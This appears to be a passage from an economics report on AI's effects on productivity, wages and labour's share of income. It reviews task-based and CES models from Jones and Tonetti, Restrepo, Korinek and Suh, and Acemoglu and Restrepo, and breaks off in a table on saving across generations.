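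The estimated GDP gain is sensitive to how unevenly AI's benefits are spread across tasks. GDP rises by 45.9 percent if more tasks have exceptionally large gains, and by less than half as much if fewer do. Changing the elasticity of substitution between 0.25 and 0.75 changes the estimate by only 2.6 percentage points. Economists know little about how the gains are distributed. Lennox and Dixon based their assumed distribution on language models' ratings of written task descriptions, which nobody has checked systematically against actual use.

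They also assume that investors supply all the capital firms want at a fixed return, and that foreigners buy 10 percent more Australian exports at given prices because AI makes them richer too. They acknowledge that world saving may not rise enough to provide that much capital. But the model leaves out new tasks and faster innovation, either of which could make the gain larger.

### Where the formula fails

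Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. When AI makes some tasks much cheaper, buyers spend a smaller part of their money on them if the elasticity across tasks (σ) is below one, so each further saving matters less. Korinek and colleagues' model gives a more accurate expression:

TFP gain = −ln[1 − x + x × e^(−(1−σ)a)] ÷ (1 − σ)

Here x is the share of all costs that AI affects and a is the gain per task. In the worked example, x is 0.12 × 0.6, or 7.2 percent, and σ is 0.5. The table shows the TFP gains, in log points, as the affected tasks get cheaper.

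| Fall in the cost of the tasks AI performs | Hulten's formula | More accurate expression |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 86% | 14.4 | 9.3 |
| 99% | 36 | 14 |
| Tasks become free | no limit | 15 |

The formula works well for savings the size of those in 2026. It greatly overstates the gain from very large savings, because the tasks that AI does not perform then limit total output. If σ were above one, the formula would understate the gain instead.

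The theorem also assumes an efficient economy. Where firms charge high mark-ups, moving workers between industries can by itself raise or lower output. Aghion and Bunel worry about market power in the AI industry, because a few large companies control much of the data and computing power and could keep new competitors out.

A forecast that assumes a fixed cost saving can miss later improvements. Jones and Tonetti note that if a firm automates a task just when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, in the past, machines improved faster by at least 5 percentage points a year. At that rate, a machine that only matches a worker today would do over 60 percent more than the worker in ten years. Trials that measure this year's saving do not include this later gain.

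The formula also leaves out new products, because it weights each saving by what people already spend on a task, and nobody can spend money on something that isn't yet for sale. Even once such products exist, GDP may understate their value. Fruits and Stout cite Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, who argue that the national accounts can miss better quality and saved time.

### Reorganisation and the J-curve

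The formula leaves out the cost of adopting AI. Firms have to redesign jobs, train staff and often replace software before they see much benefit. In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described how this distorts productivity statistics, which first dip and then climb in a J shape.

Suppose a company has 100 employees and produces $10 million a year. It assigns five of them to reorganise its work around AI for a year, and output falls to $9.5 million. The new way of working is an investment, much like a new building, but the accounts do not record it as output, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent. The next year the five return to their jobs, AI makes everyone 10 percent more productive, and output reaches $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 16 percent, although the company is only 10 percent more productive than it was at the start. The statistics therefore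 understate productivity growth while firms are investing and overstate it when the investment starts to raise output.

Electricity is the usual example of how long this can take. Early electric factories kept the layout of mills that ran on water power, with every machine connected to one central shaft. In the 1910s manufacturers finally gave each machine its own small motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work, which made the assembly line possible. Aghion and Bunel put the delay at about thirty years. Counting from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, they conclude that AI's gains should arrive within a few years of 2024. But the same delay counted from the language models of late 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s.

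The J-curve is easy to misuse because weak productivity growth is consistent with both the early stages of an AI boom and AI that will never add much. To distinguish these cases, economists need separate evidence of how much firms are investing in reorganisation, training and data. Some forecasts now start from this investment instead of from tasks. *AI as an Innovation*, MS2Discovery's summary of a talk by the economist Jonathan Haskel, gives a central estimate that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States, but only about 0.3 points in Europe.

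## What happens when machines do most tasks, or all of them

Even in the boldest of these forecasts, people still do around 70 percent of the work they do now. If machines take over much more than 30 percent of that work, output and wages depend less on how cheap the automated tasks become and more on the tasks people still do. If machines can do every task, wages depend on the cost of running the machines.

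### Weak links

Suppose a task that people pay for today becomes free and unlimited. The gain in output depends on the task's share of spending, s, and on the elasticity of substitution across tasks, σ. With σ at 0.5, the CES function becomes

1/Y = α₁/X₁ + α₂/X₂ + … + αₙ/Xₙ

where each X is the quantity of a task and each α its weight. The sum works like the time a journey takes, with one leg for each task. Output corresponds to the average speed, and a task's share of spending corresponds to its leg's share of the time. If one leg becomes instantaneous, the total time falls by the fraction s and the average speed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so free and unlimited software would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or 2 percent. Every other leg takes as long as before.

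For any σ below one, Jones and Tonetti derive

output afterwards ÷ output before = [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

The table gives output afterwards as a multiple of output before.

| Share of spending on the tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

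Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP and set σ at 0.3. Unlimited free cognitive work would then raise output by 19 percent (their paper gives 18). According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones (2026) also arrives at 19 percent in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, but assumes that cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. With that share, a 19 percent gain corresponds to a σ of 0.2. If σ were one or more, the gain would be unlimited.

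Suppose cognitive workers, other workers and the owners of capital each initially receive a third of $100 of output, or about $33. When cognitive work becomes free, it earns nothing, output rises to $119, and the other two groups split it equally. The other workers' pay rises by nearly 80 percent because buyers now spend their money on the tasks that are still scarce. But labour's share falls from 67 to 50 percent, and labour's total income falls by about a tenth.

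In this calculation, the displaced cognitive workers stay idle. If they could do the remaining tasks as well as the people and machines already doing them, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s), for a total gain of 78 percent instead of 19 percent. The earlier figures for tasks that become free assume that workers move to other tasks in this way. For an economy that has had time to adjust, 19 percent is therefore too low, but 78 percent is probably too high, because few accountants could do electrical work as well as electricians do.

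The history of computing fits a σ below one. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that goes to computers rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. With σ above one, buyers would have spent a growing share of their money on computing as it became cheaper.

If machines can never perform some tasks, those tasks eventually dominate the economy. Suppose machines can do 95 percent of tasks in unlimited quantity and people do the rest. Output then grows only as fast as people get better at their 5 percent, and labour's share of income approaches 100 percent. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which activities with slow productivity growth absorb more and more spending. Aghion and colleagues showed that such bottlenecks can hold back growth, and that growth could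 become explosive if AI fully automated both production and research.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti apply the weak-link model to the United States since 1950. They split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate)

The baseline is the growth the economy would have had if machines had improved no faster than people. Estimating it requires knowing how fast machines took over tasks. When people do fewer tasks, more labour goes into each one. Because the tasks are complements, this makes labour as a whole more effective. The annual gain is the annual fall in the share of tasks left to people, divided by 1 − σ.

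In US private business that share shrank by 1.7 percent a year. With σ at 0.3, this explains a rise of 2.4 percent a year in labour's effectiveness, slightly more than the 2.3 percent implied by the national accounts. The baseline is therefore about −0.1 percent, and improving machines account for all of the 1.2 percent annual growth in TFP. Since capital received only about a third of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Across all the sectors they studied, the gap was at least 3 points. (The figure of 5 points mentioned earlier comes from Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, and they lowered it in March.)

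They used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI system that searches for sources and writes reports, to estimate the share of tasks that machines perform. For each sector, the system first listed tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950, such as assembling engines in the motor industry. It then estimated, decade by decade, how far firms had automated each one. On average, machines performed 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

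They then calculated what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast, but firms had used them only for the tasks already automated in 1950. TFP growth in private business up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. As those tasks became cheaper, buyers would have spent less on them, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero instead of reaching 42 percent. Further improvements in the machines would have added almost nothing.

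The loss is 57 percent with a σ of 0.1. With a σ of 0.5 it is 134 percent, which means TFP would have fallen. The result depends even more on the AI system's estimates. If automation actually moved at half the estimated pace, the machines' advantage shrinks from 3.6 to 0.1 points a year, and freezing automation would have caused almost no loss. In January, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The 87 percent figure also depends on the assumption that inventors would have kept improving machines at the same rate even if firms could not put them to new uses. The figure is best read as what the model implies if the AI system's history of automation is right.

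### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Automation raises output, which pays for more research. That research improves machines, which then take over more tasks.

In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth.

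In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. No real economy can have infinite income, so the result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model, such as land or energy, limits it.

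Each simulation has three possible distant futures: machines eventually do every task, people always keep 3 percent of tasks, or people's share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Capital's share of income rises to 100 percent in the first case, falls to zero in the second and stays near its present level in the third. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth is practically the same in all three for the next 75 years. We could not tell from this decade's data which of them we are heading for.

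Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a single number, which is approximately

(people's rate of improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) ÷ output growth

Growth explodes if the number is above one. It is just under one when people improve by 0.5 percent a year, the automation rate is 1.7 percent and output grows by 3 percent. With the computer industry's automation rate of about 4 percent, it is about two. But a σ of 0.5 instead of 0.3 would raise the first figure to 1.3 if nothing else changed. Growth would then eventually explode even at the historical pace of automation, so the difference between the two simulations depends partly on σ, which economists know only roughly.

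The simulated figures are also still changing. In the January draft, income in 2060 was 19 percent above its trend instead of 13 percent. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the fast simulation reaches 13 percent by 2040.

### Will the remaining tasks last that long?

The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because he thinks AI and robots will outperform people by about 2030 at every task that growth requires. He argues that the elasticity stops mattering once no essential task needs a person. He also thinks AI systems that can transfer what they learn from one task to another have broken the historical trend, and that this break can't appear in data that end between 2017 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, say some tasks will need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or looking after a patient with dementia through a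 confused night.

His conclusion follows from his premise, and the model itself produces explosive growth when machines take over the last task. He also expects other weak links, such as energy, to remain. The dispute is therefore mostly about when robots can do general physical work. His evidence on that is thinner, and rests largely on AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks and on early demonstrations of dexterous robots. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 robot-car race.

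Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests four changes to the model. First, the model assumes that each new idea makes machines better at all tasks in fixed proportions, but in reality inventors would concentrate on the scarcest tasks because those are the most profitable to automate. Second, the model has no separate feedback in which AI improves AI. Third, it has no stock of digital workers that firms could expand at will. Fourth, people and machines never work together on the same task in the model, although better tools may speed up the tasks that hold everything else back. Each of these changes would probably raise growth, but Coey concedes that they are much easier to suggest than to model, and nobody has yet shown how large their combined effect would be.

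Economists who expect a slow change can also point to US income per person, which has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, a period that brought electricity, the combustion engine, antibiotics and computers. Conversable Economist suggests that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growth at 2 percent. If so, AI could be as important as electricity and still not raise the growth rate.

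### What economists know about the two elasticities

Nobody has measured σ for work done by AI. Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 on estimates of η, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Since η cannot be lower than σ, an estimate of η is an upper limit for σ.

They cite a research survey in which Gechert and colleagues argue for an average η of 0.3, and separate estimates by Young and by Oberfield and Raval. Autor and Kausik's estimate for the United States is much higher. The table applies each value to the CES example from the beginning, in which labour starts with 60 percent of income, capital per worker doubles and technology stays the same.

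| Source of the estimate | η | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues | 0.3 | 88% |
| Young | 0.4–0.5 | 75–81% |
| Oberfield and Raval | 0.5–0.7 | 67–75% |
| Autor and Kausik | 0.92 | 61% |
| Top of the published range | 1.5 | 54% |

US capital per worker has far more than doubled since 1950, yet labour's share has stayed far below 88 percent. If η is low, something must have been pushing income towards capital for decades, and automation is the obvious candidate.

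Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers account for that shift in demand away from labour. In the earlier example, software shifts demand away from labour by 15 percent, the wage rises by 10 percent relative to the rental rate, and the ratio of labour's share to capital's falls by 10 percent. The true η is 0.5, but a researcher who overlooked the shift would attribute the whole fall to the rise in the relative wage and conclude that η is 2. Estimates should also be higher over longer periods, because firms need time to move tasks between workers and machines.

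The value of σ depends heavily on how broadly one defines a task. Office work as a whole is a poor substitute for building work, but two ways of answering a customer's question may be close substitutes. Humlum's estimate of 0.5 compares three broad groups of occupations, so it may be too low for the narrower substitutions that AI makes possible.

The value of σ matters most when automation is extensive and cheap. Suppose machines take over half of labour's work, investors supply capital at the old return, and no new tasks appear. If c is the cost of the automated work as a fraction of its old cost, Korinek and colleagues' equations give

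labour share = 60% × [1 − 0.5 × c^(1−σ)]

| σ | Labour share if the cost falls by 36% | Labour share if the cost falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 51% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 1.2 | 27% | 12% |

If σ is below one and people still have tasks that machines don't do, improving the machines restores most of the income that labour lost to automation. If σ is even slightly above one, improving them reduces labour's income further.

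### When machines can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute. For physical work, computers control machines, and compute means computing and energy together. Restrepo assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

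Restrepo divides work into *bottleneck work* and *supplementary work*. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Crafts, hospitality and judging may be supplementary, and he suggests that academic economics may be too.

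In the long run computers do all the bottleneck work, even the kinds people do relatively best. Suppose only people did one kind of bottleneck work, such as repairing power lines. The number of repairs would stay roughly fixed while everything else grew, so each repair would become more and more valuable. Eventually it would be worth using compute for repairs too, however much compute each one took.

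From then on, a worker is worth the compute she saves. If A is the output that one more unit of compute produces,

output = A × (compute + the compute needed to replace all workers)

when all work is bottleneck work. Suppose replacing one person for a year takes 1,000 units of compute, and each unit could otherwise produce $40 of output. No employer would pay her more than $40,000, and competition ensures that none pays less. An economy with 100 such workers then looks like this:

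| Units of compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $8 million | $40,000 | 50% |
| 1 million | $44 million | $40,000 | 9% |
| 10 million | $404 million | $40,000 | 1% |

Labour's share of income tends to zero even though nobody's pay has fallen. Supplementary work doesn't prevent this, because people keep that work only while they do it for less than the compute to replace them would cost.

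This may take a long time. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers together could perform at most 10²¹ operations a second, and estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. On these figures, eight billion brains would have 80,000 to 8 million times the computers' capacity. If compute doubled every year, it would catch up in 16 to 23 years, and on this measure labour's share would still be about half then. These are only rough orders of magnitude, because AI may need much less or much more compute than a brain to do the same job.

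### Why one model has wages holding up and another has them collapsing

Restrepo proves that total wages with AGI are at least as high as they were before it. If they were lower, a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, which would be more than the rest of the economy lost when they left. The move would raise total output, but no such rearrangement can do that in a competitive economy that already uses its resources efficiently.

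Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do the tasks below a rising threshold, and only people can do the rest. In one example, each worker has ten units of capital and σ is 0.2. As machines take over tasks, the wage rises nearly sevenfold, because capital is plentiful and the people on the remaining tasks are scarce. The wage peaks when machines can do about 82 percent of tasks, and it has fallen by 85 percent by the time they can do 91 percent.

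The collapse comes before full automation because the last 9 percent of tasks don't provide enough high-wage work for everyone. Beyond that point, some people have to do tasks that machines also do, and they earn only what it would cost to use a machine for the same work. Competition then brings everyone else's pay down to the same level.

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse from a peak created by earlier automation to exactly what they were when machines did nothing. Restrepo's model has the same end point, but his proof compares an economy with AGI to one with no compute, in which all income is wages. Today's workers already benefit from two centuries of machinery, so the proof does not rule out a fall from their present wages.

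Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their reply to Restrepo titled *Discussion*, doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers. They cite Autor and Thompson's finding that pay tends to fall when machines take over the expert part of a job. They also question whether workers would still receive the full value of what they produce if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

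The collapse in that example also assumes that the amount of capital is fixed. If people save and invest, wages depend on a race between automation and the growth of the capital stock. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases with σ at 0.5:

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| The tasks left to people shrink by 1 percent a year, indefinitely | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2 percent a year |
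| Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Rapid automation at first, but many harder tasks remain | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

If each unit of capital produces half its own value every year, and depreciation takes a fifth of that, output grows by 18 percent a year after full automation. Under the same assumptions, wages keep rising in the long run as long as the tasks left to people shrink by less than 18 percent a year and never run out. Wages rise fastest when those tasks shrink by 9 percent a year, about five times the historical pace that Jones and Tonetti estimate. In this model, steady automation threatens wages much less than running out of human tasks or losing many of them within a few years.

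### Land, minerals and the supply of compute

The reassuring results weaken if production needs something that neither people nor machines can make, such as the rare earth minerals that Thompson and colleagues give as an example. People in a zone without AGI would have to compete for these resources with a far richer economy outside, so their old wages would no longer be guaranteed. Restrepo accepts this, but argues that the combined income from wages, land and minerals would still rise. He also argues that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

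That sum helps only those workers who own land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh assume that minerals receive 10 percent of income in their slowest scenario, wages peak after about 10 years. After 25 years, people earn no more than machines, even though some tasks still need a person.

Automated research, by contrast, makes every unit of compute and every worker more productive in both models, so wages can grow even after machines have taken over all production. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth becomes explosive because some of the extra output is invested in more capital, which speeds up research again. In Restrepo's model, compute grows at a fixed rate regardless of output, so growth is faster but steady. Explosive growth therefore depends on how readily the economy can turn extra output into more computers.

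Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. Better algorithms have made up for some of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. If progress in both algorithms and hardware slowed, more compute would cost proportionally more, and people could remain cheaper than AI for a long time, even at work AI was able to do.

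A shortage of compute would make the shift to automation easier for workers. If algorithms are ready but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise smoothly. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough displaces workers immediately, and pay for a skill drops suddenly when machines become able to do the last task that needs it. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with compute limiting the automation of some tasks and algorithms limiting others.

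### Paying for a person

People may prefer a person to do some work, however good the machines are. Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. He doubts that a patient would still insist on a human therapist if offered a team of superhuman AI therapists that knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. He also asks whether anyone would deny a sick child better medical care because it came from a machine.

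These examples are persuasive for services that people buy for their results. They don't apply to sport, because spectators pay to watch human effort and achievement. Thompson and colleagues, who make this point, don't think it stops growth, since the economy can expand without automating every task. But it could have a large effect on labour's share.

How much it matters again depends on an elasticity, this time between human work and everything machines make. Suppose people spend 10 percent of their income on work that only a person can do and the rest on machine-made goods, which then become 100 times as plentiful while the amount of human work stays the same.

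| Elasticity between human work and machine-made goods | Share of income spent on human work afterwards | Increase in pay, measured in machine-made goods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 10,000-fold |
| 1 | 10% | 100-fold |
| 2 | 1% | 10-fold |

Pay rises in every row, and labour's share can end up near 100 percent or near zero. Spending is likely to shift as people get richer, and Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that it has moved towards health care, entertainment and education. These past shifts cannot show where labour's share will end up, because until now a person had to provide most of these services, and buyers never had to decide how much extra to pay to have a person provide them.

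The preference for human workers may also fade. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as priests, judges and lawmakers, and show that enough of it would keep wages growing. But they note that if AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, it might be hard to justify leaving cases to people. Robot priests might also become indistinguishable from human ones, perhaps by being given a few deliberate imperfections.

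A government could also reserve tasks for people by law. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation just enough to make wages grow as fast as possible in the scenario where machines could do everything within 20 years. It has to intervene from year 14. The loss of output is small at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all the output that full automation would have made possible.

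## How replacing workers could lower output

In most of the models so far, automation could lower wages but not output. Suppose a clerk costs her employer $50,000 a year and a machine that does the same work costs $40,000. In a competitive economy, $50,000 is also roughly what she would produce in another job, and $40,000 is what the capital would produce elsewhere. If the employer buys the machine and she takes another job, the economy gains the $50,000 she produces there and loses the $40,000 the capital would have produced. The net gain of $10,000 equals the employer's saving, so with full employment firms automate only when it raises output.

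This argument fails if the employer's costs differ from what the clerk and the capital would produce elsewhere, or if the clerk doesn't find another job. It applies to net output, which is output minus the cost of the machines. GDP includes the production of the machines, so it can rise even when net output falls.

### Taxes that favour machines

Suppose taxes take $15,000 of the clerk's $50,000, and the remaining $35,000 is just enough to make the job worth her while. A machine that costs $48,000 saves her employer $2,000. If she moves to another $50,000 job, net output still rises by $2,000. But when many firms automate, wages can fall slightly and some people stop working. If she is one of them, net output falls by the $48,000 spent on the machine. She gains free time that she values at $35,000, so the country is $13,000 worse off overall.

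Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the effective US tax rate on labour is 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The effective rate on software and equipment was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. In their model, the best rates would be about 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital, and moving to them from the 2010s tax system would raise employment by 4 percent and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 percent.

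The gain in welfare would be much smaller, equal to 0.38 percent of consumption. The additional workers would give up free time, and the last tasks that firms automated had saved the firms little. The estimates therefore describe an economy that falls short of its potential, but they do not imply that automation as a whole has reduced output.

The best tax on capital depends on how strongly the supply of capital responds to it. Acemoglu and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.65. Eric Zwick, who commented on the paper, cited estimates of 6 to 14 from a temporary tax break. Robert Hall suggested that with an unlimited supply of capital, the best tax rate would be around 10 percent, about what the United States charged in the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that the elasticity was around 0.7 in the best studies, but acknowledged that the evidence is noisy.

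One proposal, for governments that cannot change the main tax rates, is a tax of about 10 percent on machines that do tasks where people have a comparative advantage. Firms would then automate such a task only if the savings exceeded the tax. Lawrence Katz doubted that tax authorities could identify these machines. He also pointed to French evidence that automation increased employment in industries facing foreign competition, where firms that do not automate may lose their customers.

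*Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, a US Census Bureau working paper, examines a tax rule that lets firms deduct the cost of new equipment sooner. Manufacturing plants that benefited more from the rule increased investment and employment, but not wages or productivity. So cheaper equipment did not, on balance, replace factory workers. AI software for office work could have a different effect, since it can do whole tasks that factory equipment cannot.

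### Wages above what workers could earn elsewhere

Some jobs pay more than the same worker could earn elsewhere, because of a union contract, a licensing rule or an employer's wish to keep staff motivated. Economists call the excess a rent. Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 but could earn, and produce, only $37,000 in another job. A machine that does her current job for $45,000 saves her employer $5,000. She then produces $37,000 elsewhere, but the machine uses up $45,000 of capital. Net output therefore falls by $8,000, even though she still has a job and replacing her made sense for her employer.

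Automation lowers net output whenever the firm's cost saving is smaller than the worker's rent, which is the part of the wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) shows that firms have the strongest incentive to automate high-rent jobs, because their wages are the highest relative to the workers' alternatives. The table applies the paper's formula but leaves out knock-on effects on other workers. It assumes that automation cuts costs by 30 percent and that each displaced worker moves to a job that pays $100 and produces $100 of output.

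| Pay in the automated job | Firm's saving | Output lost when the worker moves | Net change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $36.00 | $20 | +$16.00 |
| $135 | $40.50 | $35 | +$5.50 |
| $150 | $45.00 | $50 | −$5.00 |

The middle row is closest to their estimate for the United States between 1980 and 2016, when the jobs that firms automated paid about 35 percent more than the workers' alternatives. They infer this partly from pay within groups of workers exposed to automation, which fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where one would expect to find jobs with high rents. Exposed workers also moved out of industries and occupations with higher pay for similar workers and lower quit rates.

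In their full model, cost savings from automation raised TFP by 3 percent over those 36 years, but the loss of well-paid jobs offset 2.7 percentage points of that gain. Consumption rose by less than half a percent, while GDP rose by 14.4 percent, mainly because the economy built and used much more equipment. These results depend on the size of the rent, which they estimate at 35 percent. With a rent of 20 percent, the loss of well-paid jobs would offset only 60 percent of the savings, and with a rent of 50 percent, automation would lower TFP by 0.47 percent. The estimate has a standard error of 12 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out either case. The results also depend on an assumed cost saving of 30 percent.

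The clerk in the example could offer to work for $44,000, which is less than the machine costs and still more than she would earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that the loss disappears if wages can fall this far. They assume that whatever created the rent also prevents such a pay cut. This is plausible for a national union contract or a licence, but less so for a worker who negotiates her own pay.

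Larger savings from AI would reduce the share of the gain that lost rents offset. With the upper estimate for mid-2026, 0.45 log points, a 35 percent rent would offset a little under 60 percent of the gain. Nobody has estimated the rents in the office jobs that AI could take over. Augmentation avoids this direct loss because the worker stays in the well-paid job. So when some jobs pay rents, automation and augmentation that save the same amount do not raise TFP equally.

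### Time out of work

The displaced clerk produces nothing until she finds another job. If the capital stock is fixed, automation lowers output when the fraction of displaced workers who are unemployed exceeds the fraction of their cost that automation saves. In this report's worked example, output would fall only if more than about 40 percent of displaced workers were unemployed at the same time. For so-so automation that saves 5 percent of their cost, the threshold would be 5 percent.

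The output lost while a replaced worker is unemployed is temporary, but the saving from the machine continues. In normal times about 23 percent of unemployed Americans find a job each month, so a typical search takes a little over four months, a loss of about 36 percent of a year's output. A machine that saves 5 percent of the worker's cost would take about seven years to make up for this loss, and one that saves 36 percent would take about a year.

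Korinek and colleagues model how displaced workers search for new jobs. When AI reduces demand for office and professional workers, their wages fall only about halfway to the new market level within a year, so employers lay off those they do not want at the current wage. In the extreme scenario, these workers' efforts to find jobs in other occupations are only 4 percent as effective as those of people who already work there, compared with 17 percent in normal times. Nearly one in five office and professional workers is then unemployed in 2030, which is very roughly 12 percent of the whole labour force.

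GDP in that scenario is still 32 percent higher than without AI, so unemployment reduces the gain in output but does not eliminate it. In the modest scenario, AI raises the unemployment rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The difference partly reflects how hard it is to change occupations, which is an assumption in each scenario rather than an estimate.

The model probably understates the cost to each displaced worker, because anyone in it who changes occupation immediately earns the full wage of the new one. On the other hand, everyone in the model who changes occupation goes through unemployment, whereas in the past much of the adjustment came through retirement and young people's choice of career.

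Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argue in *Inefficient Automation* that firms automate too fast when displaced workers cannot easily borrow. These workers have to cut their spending sharply while they look for work or retrain, so a dollar now is worth much more to them than a dollar in ten years. Firms compare present costs and future gains at the market interest rate, which does not reflect how much these workers need money now. A government could therefore have reason to slow automation even if it did not care about inequality. High unemployment alone does not show that automation is too fast, since the later gains may justify it.

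Beraja and Zorzi argue that automation still raises output in the end, but that its timing is inefficient. Unemployment insurance or loans would address the cause more directly than slowing automation, but Beraja and Zorzi find that slowing it helps even when insurance is generous.

### Weak demand

Output can also fall because firms cannot sell everything the economy could produce. In the Bank of Canada model described earlier, Brault and colleagues find that augmentation and automation both cause unemployment in the sector that adopts AI. At full employment, each would raise that sector's output by about 2 percent. If the central bank leaves interest rates unchanged, output still rises after augmentation but falls after automation.

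Each firm expects to save money by automating at the current rental rate of capital, but the sector's capital is fixed, so firms that all try to automate at once only bid up that rate. Near the starting point, the model's equations imply that costs rise by about 2 percent and prices by about 0.6 percent. Customers spend a fixed amount on the sector's products, so they buy about 0.6 percent less.

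This result depends on the sector's capital being fixed. The paper acknowledges that if capital could flow in, the rental rate would rise less and costs might fall after all. Workers in the model also can't move to the other sector, which makes unemployment worse.

The central bank can restore full employment by cutting interest rates, but it cannot direct the extra spending to the AI sector. Much of that spending goes to the other sector, where everyone already has a job, so prices rise there. Reducing unemployment by one percentage point adds about 2 points to inflation, whether the AI that caused the unemployment replaces workers or assists them. Restoring full employment takes a larger rate cut when AI replaces workers, so total inflation is higher in that case.

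Inflation can also be a misleading guide for the central bank. If AI assists workers in much of the economy, falling prices there can offset rising prices elsewhere. Overall inflation then looks normal even though workers in the AI sector would be unemployed without lower interest rates. Keeping people employed at their old wages may also delay their move to other work, which they will eventually have to make.

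Automation can also weaken demand by moving income to people who spend less of it. Brault and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Fornaro and Wolf in which this causes a slump. If $5 of every $100 of income moves from workers who spend 90 percent of it to owners who spend 50 percent, total spending falls by $2. Lower interest rates can encourage firms and households to spend the difference, but not if rates are already close to zero. In that case, output falls if the lost spending is larger than the gain from automation.

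### Lower wages and less saving

In that slump, owners of capital save too much. Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff argued in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012) that output can also fall over several generations because workers save too little. In their model, people save out of their wages while they are young and live on their savings when they are old. When machines replace young workers, those workers earn and save less, so the next generation has less capital to work with and earns even less.

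As a simplified example, suppose machines perform four of ten equally important tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. Output is 100 and wages are 60. Young people save half their wages, and retired people spend everything they have. Capital wears out within a generation, so the 30 that one generation saves is all the capital the next one has. Then machines take over a fifth task, which raises output by 5 percent with the existing capital. From then on, output is 105 × (capital/30)^0.5, and wages are half of output.

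| | Capital | Output | Wages | Saving for the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 30.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 |
| First generation | 30.0 | 105.0 | 52.5 | 26.3 |
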